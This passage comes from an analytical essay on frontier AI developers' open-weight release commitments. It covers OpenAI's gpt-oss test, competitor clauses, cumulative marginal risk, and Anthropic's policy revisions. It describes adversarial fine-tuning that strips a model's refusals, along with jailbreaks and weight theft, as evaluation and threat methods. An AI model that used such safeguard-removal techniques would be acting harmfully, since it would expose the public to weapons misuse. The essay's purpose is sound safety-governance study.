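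Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements last with little enforcement. The arms cuts at the end of the Cold War were large, but the Soviet system whose behaviour they were meant to change was disappearing. They also grant that new ideas, technologies and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. The selection problem doesn't prove that enforcement is always necessary, but it means that a high compliance rate cannot prove that enforcement is unnecessary.

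The same reasoning applies to AI developers, which choose both whether to promise and where to set their thresholds. A promise that no model has triggered has not yet required its developer to act differently, so ten developers with perfect but untested records are no better evidence than one that such promises hold. If a company would never publish its weights anyway, a promise to withhold them changes little if anything, even after a model crosses the threshold.

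### What could make a cheap promise hold

Breaking a promise can become more damaging to a developer over time. Staff may join because of the promise, customers may prefer the company for it, and lawmakers may leave a gap in a law because of it. All of them can retaliate if the developer backs down. After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that abandoning a promise has negative consequences even when it is the right decision. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them. Habryka thought the policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold it accountable. Otherwise, a company could escape the consequences of breaking any promise by finding a good enough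 reason to break it.

The cost of breaking a promise, c, can also fall. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one AI company weakens its standards, others face market incentives to follow, and a company that backs down after its rivals will probably attract less blame. The gain from breaking the promise, G, may meanwhile be growing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, makes a similar point about companies' voluntary promises to share information with the American government, which it expects to prove insufficient as transparency becomes more costly. For a promise to become more secure over time, c has to grow faster than G.

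Schelling suggests that parties that do not yet trust each other can build trust through small bargains, in which each risks little and gains a record worth protecting. A developer could apply this by setting some thresholds low enough that it occasionally has to withhold or delay a minor release. Outsiders would learn more from that than from a single high threshold that may first matter when the stakes are enormous.

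But if c is as large as possible and the threshold is wrong, a developer may keep its promise and withhold a useful model that poses little danger. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls rigid commitments a "double-edged sword" for this reason. By then he was working at Anthropic and had led the revision of its policy, so he was defending his own decision.

Even a promise that would not hold can prompt a company to prepare. Karnofsky says that he and METR designed these policies partly as "forcing functions", relying on companies' wish to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards. He thinks Anthropic, for example, would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) without something very much like its policy. The work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common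 goal. He is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

This is good evidence that a promise can change what a company does before its final clause is tested. It is less reassuring for open weights, because much of that work went into classifiers that screen traffic on the developer's own systems and do not protect a downloaded model. The incentive to prepare also seems to depend on whether the target is achievable. Karnofsky reports that the urgency faded when Anthropic turned to its next level of safeguards, which looked out of reach in the time available. He also felt that the company's risk assessments came under "distortive pressure". A promise would begin to bend if a company that could not build the required safeguards in time avoided delay by concluding that its model was less dangerous.

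Finally, some leaders may fear the harm enough to keep their word no matter what they lose by it. With an h of 250, even the high-stakes developer withholds its weights, but it would do so without a promise. Outsiders cannot learn how much its leaders care from a statement that a careless rival would also make. They learn more if the company gives up revenue while its competitors carry on. If a successor with an h of 20 later takes over, the promise again deters release only by as much as the company would lose by breaking it.

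### Observations that would favour each view

If no model has triggered a promise, we can't tell whether the developer would keep it. The useful evidence comes from cases in which the developer had something to lose by keeping its promise, though no single case settles the question.

| What to examine | Favours the view that early promises bind | Favours the view that cheap promises give way |
|---|---|---|
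| A valuable model reaches the threshold | The developer withholds the weights and loses revenue or standing | The developer publishes them without meeting its own conditions |
| A test result is borderline | The developer treats the model as having crossed, or delays release to test further | The developer changes the test or the comparison after seeing the result |
| The developer revises its terms | It tightens them, or corrects them long before a release depends on them | It loosens them when a valuable release is close |
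| A rival releases a comparable model | The developer measures the remaining risk and still withholds if it is too high | The developer cites the rival without measuring what its own release would add |
| The developer backs down | Staff leave, customers object or lawmakers act, and other developers take note | Criticism fades quickly and other developers follow |
| The developer prepares for the threshold | It filters data or builds other safeguards before it needs them | It starts after training, or gives up when the requirement looks too hard |

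## Who decides that the threshold has been crossed: OpenAI's gpt-oss test

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, its researchers trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them, then checked whether those copies crossed a threshold the company had set in April. This is the clearest documented case of a developer testing an open model against its own promise. OpenAI wanted to release the model, and finding that it had crossed the threshold would probably have stopped the release.

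### What counts as "High"

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical ability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives someone with only basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help must be meaningful compared with what that person could do with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

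The fixed 2021 baseline keeps the biology threshold from changing over time. If OpenAI compared each model with whatever was already available, better chatbots would raise the baseline, and an ability that once counted as High could later be rated lower. DeepSeek's 2026 policy allows something like this, because a model can drop into a lower tier when a rival publishes a stronger one.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its framework does not separately ban publishing such a model's weights, but in practice it comes close. OpenAI guards against malicious users by making the model refuse harmful requests, monitoring use, and limiting access to people it trusts. It could not rely on any of these safeguards after publishing the weights. The framework also requires strict security for High models, which makes little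 sense if anyone can download the weights.

### Testing what an attacker could make

Tests of the released version show little about how dangerous an open model is. On written questions about creating a biological threat, gpt-oss-120b scored roughly zero because it refused to answer. A fine-tuned copy scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. The developer therefore has to ask what other people could turn the model into. OpenAI's framework requires testers to approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model, and to fine-tune it if the company plans to publish the weights.

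*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by the OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), describes how they ran the test. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They did not train a copy for self-improvement because they thought the model was nowhere near that threshold. OpenAI did not release the altered copies.

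This was a demanding test, but a real attacker might still do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and incomplete and that they gave the model only simple tools. They also think an attacker might gain something by training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Under its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it promises to reassess its tests as techniques improve. A worrying reassessment of gpt-oss would come too late to withhold its weights, which are already public.

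One result complicates the case for filtering training data, because it shows that a developer cannot assume a partial cut has made its model safer. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but had not done so for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology. This does not show that thorough filtering fails, since halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing all the hazardous material.

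### Just below o3

OpenAI mainly compared the models with o3, a closed model it had already rated below High, and also with human experts. The table combines the biology results from Wallace and colleagues, who tested a near-final version, with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% for experts | Above |
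| Virology troubleshooting | 40% on average | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Above 63% but not above 80% |
| ProtocolQA, on errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below |

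In Wallace and colleagues' internal biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice questions and did worse on the other tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests, and the two models performed about equally on average.

In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI tested models on five exercises in simulated computer networks, and no model completed any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon on promising approaches. Developers try to fix these weaknesses anyway to make models more useful, so a later model could become much better at hacking without special training.

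OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model was not High in either area. In biology, the decisive evidence seems to have been the model's weak troubleshooting. OpenAI acknowledged its "notable strength" on written biology questions, but said it fell short on complex laboratory procedures and could not interpret images. The distinction is sensible because a novice who knows the theory may still be unable to make an experiment work.

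But the ruling also depended on how the group combined the results. Suppose a model has an even chance of beating the experts on each of five unrelated tests. A developer that requires five wins will rate it High about 3% of the time, and one that requires a single win will do so about 97% of the time. Real results tend to rise and fall together, which narrows the gap, but the choice still matters for a model with mixed results like gpt-oss. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates a model may have crossed the threshold. It has published no formula for combining these scores, and its framework leaves the ruling to "holistic judgment".

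The comparison with o3 shows where gpt-oss stood relative to a model OpenAI had already rated, but any leniency in o3's rating would carry over to gpt-oss.

### What the release would add

OpenAI also asked whether publishing gpt-oss-120b would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, though the framework did not require this. Once the Safety Advisory Group had ruled that the model was below High, the promise no longer barred publication, however much the model might add to what was already available. The framework left OpenAI to decide whether to publish a model below the threshold, and the comparison with other open models was relevant to that decision. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company would have few ways to intervene after publication.

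OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release might add "a small amount" of new biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. On most tests, another open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model they tested, and on TroubleshootingBench it was clearly ahead of the others even without fine-tuning. The gap may have been smaller than measured, because the researchers did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. Even so, OpenAI released the model knowing that it might slightly increase the danger and that the release could not be reversed.

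The result also depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through the process, other Chinese developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI added to the comparison and found competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Releasing gpt-oss then looked less significant, although the model itself was no safer. OpenAI had also set no figure for a "significant" advance, so outsiders could not tell how large a lead would have led it to withhold the weights.

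Wallace and colleagues share the concern that small additions can accumulate across a series of open releases until they reach OpenAI's High threshold or its even more dangerous Critical level. They recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute risk, which the High threshold is designed to capture.

### The company rules on itself

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. The group makes recommendations to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. That person makes the final decision, may accept any remaining risk and can decide without consulting the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations.

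These are real checks, but they are all internal to OpenAI, which would have to give up the release if it found that the model had crossed the threshold. This matters even if everyone acts in good faith. Testers decide how long to keep trying to make the model more dangerous, and the people who judge the results decide which ones are most informative. If each choice is reasonable but slightly favors release, a borderline model will tend to be judged below the threshold.

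The incentive is stronger for open models, because a finding of High restricts the developer more. Less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed system that it treated as High in biology but could still release with safeguards. Treating gpt-oss as High would probably have ruled out an open release. A company's willingness to rate its closed models High is therefore weak evidence that it would do the same for an open one.

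Nothing in the published results suggests that OpenAI relaxed its threshold for gpt-oss. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on almost every internal test, even though OpenAI had trained it to be as dangerous as possible. But because OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and judged the results, it could have reached the same verdict on a more dangerous model, particularly one whose results were close to the threshold.

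### What outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. The reviewers received an early draft of the study and unpublished details about the data and tests, and could question the researchers for an hour. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. Among other changes, it did more training on troubleshooting, where the model was weak, and added a test whose answers the model could not have found online. By prompting changes like these, the review made a finding of High more likely.

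However, OpenAI's guidelines limited what the reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern additional tests or ways of bringing out dangerous abilities, and it had to be relevant to catastrophic risk. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group, but the reviewers had no power to declare that the model had crossed the threshold or to stop the release.

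OpenAI rejected three of the highly urgent recommendations and published its reasons. One of these recommendations was to let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best one. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain from doing it in the rest.

Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided a unique signal and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. Keeping the test favoured release because gpt-oss had fallen short on it. But changing the criteria mid-decision would have set a bad precedent, and the model also fell short on the newer TroubleshootingBench. It would be better to settle the criteria before the next model is ready.

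The remaining recommendation was to measure how much an open model could help with tasks that closed models refuse. OpenAI argued that this would reveal little, because closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks that made up most of its tests. That may be true, but relying on harmless tasks is a weakness of the tests, because a closed model may score higher on them and still be less useful to an attacker if it refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI's comparison with o3's scores therefore left out part of what makes an open model attractive for misuse.

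In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI's approach depends on "a moving target", is tied to an internal framework and lacks external oversight. The first objection is fair for the comparison with other open models, but less so for the High threshold in biology, which has a fixed 2021 baseline. Outsiders did scrutinise the method, but none had authority over the decision. Özcan and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Nobody required either company to do as much testing as OpenAI had done.

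### A release worth delaying

OpenAI had a good deal to gain from releasing gpt-oss. After the success of DeepSeek's open models, its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness (Fortune, 2025). The release also didn't put OpenAI's main business at risk, because the company kept its most advanced models closed and could still sell access to them.

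OpenAI postponed the release twice. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* says that Altman hinted at something "unexpected and quite amazing" around the time of the first delay but never explained it. The second delay came in July 2025, a week before the planned launch, when Altman said the company needed more safety tests and time to review "high-risk areas" but gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, on the reason for extra care with an open model: "This one can't be deprecated". OpenAI published the weights less than four weeks after the second delay.

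The July delay is modest evidence in favour of early promises. OpenAI put off a release it had already announced while rivals were publishing strong open models. The threshold was already a concern, since OpenAI executives had said in June that they expected forthcoming models to reach High in biology, as Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported. But waiting a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a release, and delaying to run tests shows only that a company wants to know the answer, which it might not accept if it is unwelcome.

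Of the four possible outcomes for a promise, gpt-oss best fits "never triggered", because on a reasonable reading the model stayed below High. OpenAI published enough detail for outsiders to distinguish this from a bent promise, and it followed its procedure even though it had something to gain from skipping it. The case is good evidence that a written threshold can make a developer carry out a serious test, but hardly any evidence about what the developer would do if the model reached High.

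### Since gpt-oss

OpenAI's models have since moved well past the threshold. In July 2026 the company released three GPT-5.6 models and treated all of them, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In September it rated a later model, Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.

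OpenAI could release Luna because it runs the model on its own servers, where automated systems block some unsafe answers as the model produces them and look for suspicious patterns across conversations. Neither safeguard would apply to a downloaded copy. An open-weight model with Luna's abilities would presumably count as High even without fine-tuning, so OpenAI would have to withhold the weights, find a safeguard that survives release, or loosen its rules.

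Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold. They said that continuing to release models safely would probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks.

OpenAI announced several new models between 22 September and 4 November 2026, none of them open-weight. Six weeks is too short to show a change of policy. A company can also decide not to publish a model's weights without announcing that it considered doing so, so if a High finding led OpenAI to keep a model closed, outsiders might never learn that the promise had worked.

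## Clauses that loosen the promise when a competitor releases first

A competitor clause in a developer's framework lets it admit that its model has crossed the threshold and still release the model with weaker safeguards. These clauses address a real problem, because a company that holds back alone may fall behind without making anyone safer. But they differ widely in how badly a rival has to behave before the company may loosen its rules, and in what the company must then tell the public.

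### From emergencies to ordinary competition

In the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) envisaged loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it. AI also had to be useful in stopping the state. A commercial rival publishing a strong model would not have been such an emergency.

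A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a much broader clause. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reason given was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", whereas in 2023 Anthropic would have loosened its rules to help stop a dangerous actor. Outsiders would struggle to check a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold. Anthropic kept the footnote unchanged in May 2025.

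OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause. Critics objected to OpenAI's statement, quoted by Fortune (2025), that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework is stricter than that statement suggests. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a model. It may then lower its requirements only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it announces the change, and its safeguards still protect better than the rival's.

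That last condition matters for open weights. If a rival published the weights of a dangerous model, OpenAI could relax the controls on its own hosted service and still have more protection than the rival, which could not control downloaded copies. On this reading, OpenAI usually could not justify publishing its own weights in response, because it would lose the same controls. It would first need a safeguard that survives release and is better than the rival's, such as more thorough filtering of the training data.

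OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' dangerous models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the clause's three conditions do not apply to that review.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) warned that the company's adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) omits this warning, but the company now considers rivals in its ordinary release decisions. It reasons that if similar public models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". A rival's weak safeguards therefore count in favour of release, whereas OpenAI's clause requires OpenAI to remain more careful than the rival.

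Google DeepMind can also accept less security than it recommends for a dangerous model if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It must separately find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable, but a rival's model can help it reach that conclusion too.

As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it promises less by default and will do more if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

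| Clause | Condition | Who decides | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor threatens imminent global catastrophe | The board, after consulting governments and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body | Its case for loosening the rules, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | The board, after consulting the trust | The overall risk from AI, including its own models |
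| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | The change, and evidence that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | No separate trigger, since rivals' models are one factor in each decision | Google DeepMind | Nothing specific to the comparison under this provision |
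| Anthropic, 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic justifies proceeding partly by its small marginal risk | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy; the board and trust must also approve if this argument plays a major role | How its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how this affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation |

The 2024 clause also required Anthropic to invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate. None of the clauses lets an outsider decide whether the condition has been met. The 2026 review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company's framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability, and the other companies' frameworks largely do the same. Williams and Freund point out that a company needing an escape clause to release a model therefore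 has a reason to argue that the added risk is small even when it is not.

### When withholding protects nobody

The best argument for considering marginal risk is that withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download one that is just as dangerous. An attacker who cannot get the new model will use the old one. Meanwhile, researchers and businesses lose whatever the new model does better.

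Suppose an attacker using the best existing open model has a 10% chance of success. If the new model gives the attacker the same chance, publishing it adds no risk. If it raises the chance to 12%, publishing it adds two percentage points of risk, and the developer should weigh those two points, rather than the full 12%, against the benefits.

But publishing a new model can raise the risk even if it is no more dangerous than the existing one when each is tested alone, because an attacker can use both. Suppose an attack has two steps, and the existing model gives an attacker a 50% chance of completing the first and a 20% chance of completing the second. The chance of completing both is 10%. A new model with those chances reversed also gives 10%. An attacker who uses each model for the step it does best has a 25% chance, so publishing the new model raises the risk by 15 percentage points.

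A new model can also add risk by being smaller, cheaper to run or easier to obtain. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, observes that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and performance. This observation is about ordinary users, and attackers may care less about which model they use, but it is still a reason to doubt that a new model adds no risk just because a Chinese model already matches it.

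### Fifteen small steps

Even if each comparison is accurate, small increases can add up. For example, if a rule allowed developers to publish any model that scores up to 5% above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability, each release would become the baseline for the next.

| Releases at the limit | Best open model's score, starting from 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 105 |
| 5 | 128 |
| 9 | 155 |
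| 15 | 208 |

After fifteen releases, the permitted level has more than doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), although no developer has broken the rule. Five developers each publishing three such models a year would reach that level in one year, and each could truthfully say that its own releases had added little. A fixed threshold of 150 would have blocked the ninth release.

The example shows only that a limit on each step does not limit the total. Real releases will not all go to the limit, and doubling a test score could less than double the danger, or much more than double it if the models became good enough along the way for novices to succeed. OpenAI's clause has this weakness if the company judges each reduction in safeguards separately, because several reductions that do not "meaningfully" increase the risk individually could do so together. OpenAI considered the marginal risk of gpt-oss in addition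 to applying a fixed threshold.

### Baselines that stay put

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date, as OpenAI does with 2021 in its High threshold for biology. OpenAI also gives 2021 as an example baseline in its criterion that a danger be "net new", which it based partly on Meta's framework. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic compared what people could do with its model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Google DeepMind used the AI technology of 2024 as the baseline for one of its cybersecurity thresholds.

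Testers will find such comparisons harder to make over time, as the conditions of 2021 or 2023 become more difficult to recreate. Anthropic acknowledged that its own comparison was already "hard to make in practice". The rule also becomes more restrictive as technology spreads, and may eventually prevent a company from publishing a model much weaker than those anyone can download. The company will then want a way around it.

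A fixed baseline also has little effect if it applies to only one part of the promise. OpenAI and Anthropic used fixed dates to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, so a rival's release could not change the model's rating. But after such a release, their competitor clauses let them weaken the safeguards that the rating required.

The alternative is to leave other AI models out of the baseline. Anthropic did this in 2023 to avoid a "race to the bottom". It could lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find, but not because other companies' language models were equally dangerous. This distinction is sensible because better defences reduce the harm a model can do, whereas a second dangerous model does not make the first safer. The drawback is that a developer must withhold a model even when doing so protects nobody.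 The distinction may also become harder to apply as people publish AI-written instructions online, where they become part of the ordinary information an attacker can find.

A compromise would allow small steps but cap their total. A clause might let developers exceed the best open model by 5%, but not go beyond 120% of the level on a stated date. In the example above, this would block the fourth release, which would reach about 122. None of the five clauses compared contains such a cap.

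### The strongest open models are Chinese

The rivals these clauses anticipate already exist. The two strongest open-weight models in Lambert's October 2026 comparison are Chinese. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Z.AI released GLM-5.3 on 18 August. Meta's Muse Spark Open, the best American open model by a wide margin, ranks behind both and close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, from the American company Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open models would have outranked the best Western one. Lambert estimates that the recent American releases roughly halved the gap between the two countries' best open models.

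The gap between open and closed models is harder to express as a single number. Özcan and colleagues cite 2024 research by Epoch AI, which found that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Those figures are too old to describe the models of 2026, but the wide range suggests that one average may not fit every kind of danger. The best closed models were still ahead in October 2026. A few days before it released Muse Spark Open, Meta announced closed models that Lambert ranks alongside those of OpenAI and Google, and behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

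These rankings measure general ability, but the case for using a competitor clause depends on dangerous ability. The two can differ, as gpt-oss's uneven biology results showed. OpenAI's 2025 comparison of that model with Kimi K2 is also weak evidence about Kimi K3, which was released a year later. A company that wants to cite Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 as its reason for publishing a dangerous model should first fine-tune the rival model as thoroughly as its own and test both for the same danger.

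### What Chinese developers have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published safety policies in December 2025, none from a Chinese developer. The developers are mostly American companies, along with Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Z.AI is absent, although it promised in Seoul to publish a framework by early 2025. It either missed the deadline or published something METR didn't count. Moonshot AI is also absent, but it was not among the original Seoul signatories.

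Chinese law did not fill the gap either. The government's 2023 interim rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that they mainly concern content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The rules put less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected abilities.

Chinese developers have since paid more attention to open weights. For example, the 2026 guide by Z.AI and Concordia AI recommends a lower danger threshold for open weights than for closed models. The advice is useful, but recommending a practice to the industry is a weaker commitment than promising to withhold one's own next model.

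DeepSeek has made a promise of that kind, but it requires documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin only when a model reaches the level of the leading closed ones. If competitors keep improving their closed models, DeepSeek's open models could become much more dangerous and still remain just below that level. They would still face the policy's intermediate checks, but not its strictest requirement.

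### Whether one holdout is enough

A single developer outside the agreement can seriously undermine it. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Since nobody can recall the weights, the cautious company's restraint then protects people only from the risk its own model would have added. Anthropic says that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

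In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' risk reduction, and to delay development if necessary, once it has models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. But this promise applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such models, or is about to, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If that evidence is missing for even one competitor, the promise does not apply. Anthropic separately promises to delay when it has a clear lead, but that promise lapses when it no longer believes it has one.

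A rival's release also changes the developer's incentives. It can make a promise easier to break by giving the developer an excuse and reducing the additional harm its leaders would feel responsible for. It may reduce the benefit of publishing too, since users already have a free alternative. But a company that relies on open models to attract users may feel more pressure to publish when a rival's model is popular.

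However, a holdout's release weakens the case for withholding other models only if they are no more dangerous than the one it published. Kimi K3 gives OpenAI or Anthropic no good reason to publish the weights of a much more dangerous model. Withholding that model still denies attackers its additional abilities until an open model catches up, and even a few months could give software companies time to fix vulnerabilities. If the leading developers treated the first careless release as permission to publish everything, they would do far more damage than the holdout did.

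A holdout can also change its mind, as DeepSeek's new policy suggests. That is less likely if other companies have abandoned their own promises and can no longer ask it to join them. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation in which careful companies pause while others continue without strong safeguards had "not yet arisen".

One non-participant therefore does not make everyone's commitments meaningless, but it affects some developers much more than others. The leaders in closed models can still prevent a large increase in danger by withholding their weights. Meta and other developers whose open models trail the Chinese ones have a weaker case for restraint, and they are also the most likely to want to publish. Their best excuse would be that a Chinese model is already equally dangerous, which could be true but cannot be established from general rankings. Under the existing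 clauses, the company that wants to release the model decides whether the evidence is good enough.

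## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have rewritten their frameworks

A company that can rewrite its own framework has little need for a competitor clause, because it can change any term that constrains it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised theirs. Anthropic made the most explicit retreat in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so its history is evidence about conditional promises in general rather than about withholding weights. The case is still unusually well documented, because the company logs changes to its framework and its employees have argued publicly about the largest one.

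### Anthropic's first version and its lapses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people make dangerous weapons. Anthropic described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to know more by the time it needed them. In a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, the company said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

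In October 2024 Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of the letter of the policy. It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced a test of autonomy without updating the policy, although the change arguably required an update. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and it did not design the tests in one area to provide the safety margin the policy called for.

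Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and outsiders might never have learned of them if it hadn't disclosed them. But its new policy relaxed two of the requirements it had missed, extending the testing deadline from three months to six and dropping the fixed safety margin. Anthropic explained that the short deadline had made its teams test often instead of testing well, and that nobody could yet predict how large the margin should be. Both explanations are believable, but the changes also show how easily a company can replace a requirement it missed with a weaker one.

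The October 2024 version also loosened some rules and tightened others. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would automatically have triggered stricter safeguards, but under the new version it would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research and introducing written reports on models' abilities and safeguards. It kept the central rule that it could deploy or even store a model only if the model was well short of the thresholds or had the required safeguards.

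### Two changes shortly before ASL-3

In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had cited the original version of this commitment in 2023, in reply to a critic who complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Anthropic now said that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels, and it promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards. Less than two months later, it put ASL-3 safeguards into effect while the next level was still largely undefined.

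On 14 May 2025, days before those safeguards took effect, Anthropic also narrowed the range of thieves from whom ASL-3 security had to protect model weights. The policy had already made an exception for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees secretly working for a capable government. Anthropic widened this exception to cover all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that worked on every request was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that few employees would be able to steal the weights.

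Sceptics of early promises predict that a company will loosen a term just before it has to comply, as happened here. Anthropic may be right that theft was less likely than a jailbreak. But an insider who stole the weights and posted them online would also give everyone an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not patch downloaded copies as it can patch a jailbreak on its own servers.

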